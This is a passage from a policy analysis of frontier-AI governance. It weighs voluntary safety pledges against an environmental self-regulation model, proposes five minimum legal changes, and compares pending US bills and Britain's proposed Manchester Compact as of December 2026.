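| Monitoring and reporting | A monitoring system with independent inspectors | Not met |
| Cost of administration | Proportionate to the goals | Met: nobody administers it |
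| Sustainability | Consistent with wider environmental aims | Not relevant |
| Incentive compatibility | Other pressures must not push companies the opposite way | Not met |

The failure on incentives is the hardest to fix. The directive recognised that self-regulation is unlikely to work when market pressure pushes companies the other way. Anthropic gave such pressure as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

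The failure on objectives would be easier to fix. Signatories could set separate dates by which every company will have a framework, outsiders will have evaluated each flagship model, and each company's protection of model weights will meet a named security standard. An inspector could check all of these without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

To be representative, an AI club would need to cover close to 100 per cent of developers above its threshold, because one frontier developer outside the pledge could account for most of a country's risk. With printers, by contrast, if 20 per cent waste electricity, the harm is roughly a fifth of what it would be if all of them did.

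The Commission could also credibly threaten printer manufacturers because the directive had already given it the power to regulate printers. The US government has no such standby power over frontier developers. A country that wanted conditional recognition for its pledges could pass a short law letting a minister impose the pledge's text on every developer if an independent inspector found companies breaking it. Ministers might never use the power, but a developer could no longer escape the pledge's duties by leaving it.

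### Credit for matching elements

A club could also recognize the parts of a regime that match its own and keep its full requirements for the rest. CSIS found four measures in all nine of the frameworks it compared: a safety framework, publication of that framework, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. The Seoul pledge has all four and a promise to protect model weights. It has no incident reporting or whistleblower protection, so a club would keep its own rules on those.

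Credit could exempt a developer from a duty under the club's rules, or it could only let the developer use its documents from home as evidence that it has met the duty. The second is much safer. The EU's AI Office could accept a framework that an American developer had already published, along with test results from the US government's testing centre, and ask only for what was missing. The developer would avoid some duplicate work, but would still have to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act if it later dropped its pledge.

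One element of a law can be comparable in some cases and not in others. California's SB 53 sets a shorter reporting deadline for life-threatening incidents than the EU does, but it does not require reporting a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. An examiner could credit California for the first kind of incident and not the second. SB 53's equivalence clause, which lets a federal reporting standard replace California's, works at about this level of detail.

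Somebody would have to make many such comparisons and repeat them whenever either side changed its rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the White House pledges, the EU Code and the state laws do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Khan sees harmonising them as a substantial project in itself.

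The elements also depend on each other. A careful risk assessment achieves little if the developer can raise its threshold after seeing the result, so credit for the assessment should depend on whether the threshold is fixed. If each element counted separately, a government could get credit for everything that is easy to write down without ever setting up a regulator.

### The smallest set of legal changes

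The weaknesses of the pledges suggest five legal changes that a country would need to pass:

1. **A duty to publish and follow a safety framework.** It must apply to every frontier developer, including companies that never signed a pledge and those that, like Mistral, signed one without publishing a framework.
2. **An authority that can demand information.** It should also receive incident reports by a deadline. Without this, the authority learns only what companies choose to disclose.
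3. **Outside verification.** Somebody independent has to check whether staff did what the framework describes.
4. **Penalties large enough to matter.** By the same break-even calculation as for California, a breach worth $100 million with a one-in-four chance of being caught calls for a maximum above $400 million. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, that is 0.8 per cent.
5. **Notice before a commitment is weakened.** SB 53 accepts an explanation afterwards. An examiner needs the warning beforehand, and for longer than the club takes to react, perhaps 90 days. Changes that tighten a framework could apply at once.

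A country that made these changes would no longer rely on pledges alone, but its developers could still write their own frameworks, as they do in Europe. The list leaves out licensing, fixed risk thresholds and government approval of releases because the EU does not generally require them for frontier models. It also leaves out the power to stop a dangerous model, which the EU does have. A club that asked for adequate protection might accept that omission, but one that asked for essentially equivalent protection would probably add the power as a sixth requirement.

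Many American groups would consider the list too weak. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and others asked for safety standards set by the government, which they called a minimum. They do not trust companies to set their own rules. Khan adds that annual audits of a laboratory's compliance with its own framework do not check whether its public reports are complete.

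Regulators can reduce this problem without writing every standard themselves. They can list the risks that each framework must address and require each company to justify its thresholds to an outside verifier. But the ARI letter is right that the five changes would make companies' promises enforceable without making them strict.

### The bills before Congress

None of the federal proposals was law on 5 December 2026.

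| Proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | Outside checks | Main weakness against the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July and since revised | Independent verifiers | Framework duty covers only larger developers (July text) |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verifiers | No Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Most measures start after 18 months |
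| Anthropic's draft | Leaked on 16 October | Registered evaluators, whom the laboratories may pay | High bar for blocking a model |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to two committees the same day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model would publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents.

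The FRONTIER Act's framework duty would apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A developer with revenue of $300 million would not be subject to California's framework duty but could be subject to this one. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain an independent verifier that could access their records at any time.

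The July bill would also fix two faults in California's reporting rules. Developers would have to report theft of model weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. In the example of a skipped test worth $100 million, the breach would have to last 100 days for the penalty to match the gain, even if the developer was certain to be caught.

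The July version is mixed on the other points. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would receive reports, set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers, but the summary lists no general power to demand documents. The summary also does not mention notice before a developer weakens its framework, though the under secretary would define which changes count as material. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard resembles the loosest part of xAI's framework, and a foreign examiner might find it hard to accept.

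The July version would also have displaced the state laws on frontier AI safety. Khan had warned in June about the danger of state law disappearing before the federal rules work. The under secretary would have had 180 days to write the main rules, which could easily have been late. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled what a reportable incident was. An examiner who assessed the United States during such a gap would find less binding law than before the bill passed.

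Trahan has since published a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares it with the two newer bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The article describes the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

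Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's office announced the bill on 3 December, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. If the bill became law, the United States would have stricter release rules than the EU. The bill would also replace the Trump administration's improvised approach, in which a developer cannot know in advance what will trigger an intervention.

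The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the whole list. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said the aim was that safety "never depends on a company's promise". The bill would require frameworks and incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, and models would have to meet government standards.

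It would then matter much less if a developer weakened its own framework, because the government's standards would still apply. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so victims would not have to rely on the uncertain law of negligence.

The main problem is the delay before most of the bill applies. If Congress passed it in January 2027, emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would not apply until July 2028. During that period, a club could recognise the United States for one year at a time and renew only if the regulator had met its deadlines. The club should count a rule from the day it applies, even if enforcement starts later, since the EU's own duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them.

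Anthropic's draft bill would help least. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the text that Politico obtained. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

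Anthropic's draft bill would provide some outside verification, but it would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. This concern is reasonable because the government used export controls against Anthropic in June without having to show an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic says the draft reflects proposals it has advocated since June.

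Congress has little time left this year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may improve the stricter proposals' chances, but President Trump could still veto them.

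The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. An examiner could give credit for any audits that follow. But the deadline, like the Force's earlier mandate on incident reports, is weak because a task force cannot create penalties.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to reach an international agreement before it writes its own law. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

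- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails overlap with the list of legal changes. The proposal does not address penalties, a duty to follow a framework, or notice before a company weakens one. For now, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering them evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, which is how Britain already works with them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that dedicated legislation would come only after international agreement, despite pressure from members of parliament.

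If governments signed the Compact, an examiner could count it as an international commitment, as EU data protection law allows. It would carry more weight than the Seoul Declaration if it obliged each government to pass the rules into law by a set date. A promise only to support the four guardrails would place no new obligations on developers.

The Compact might be more useful as a benchmark. Frontier AI lacks the international standards that help European regulators compare clearing houses. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If other governments adopted them, a club could test the United States, Britain and the EU against the same text, and none could object to being judged by a rival's statute. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and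 China.
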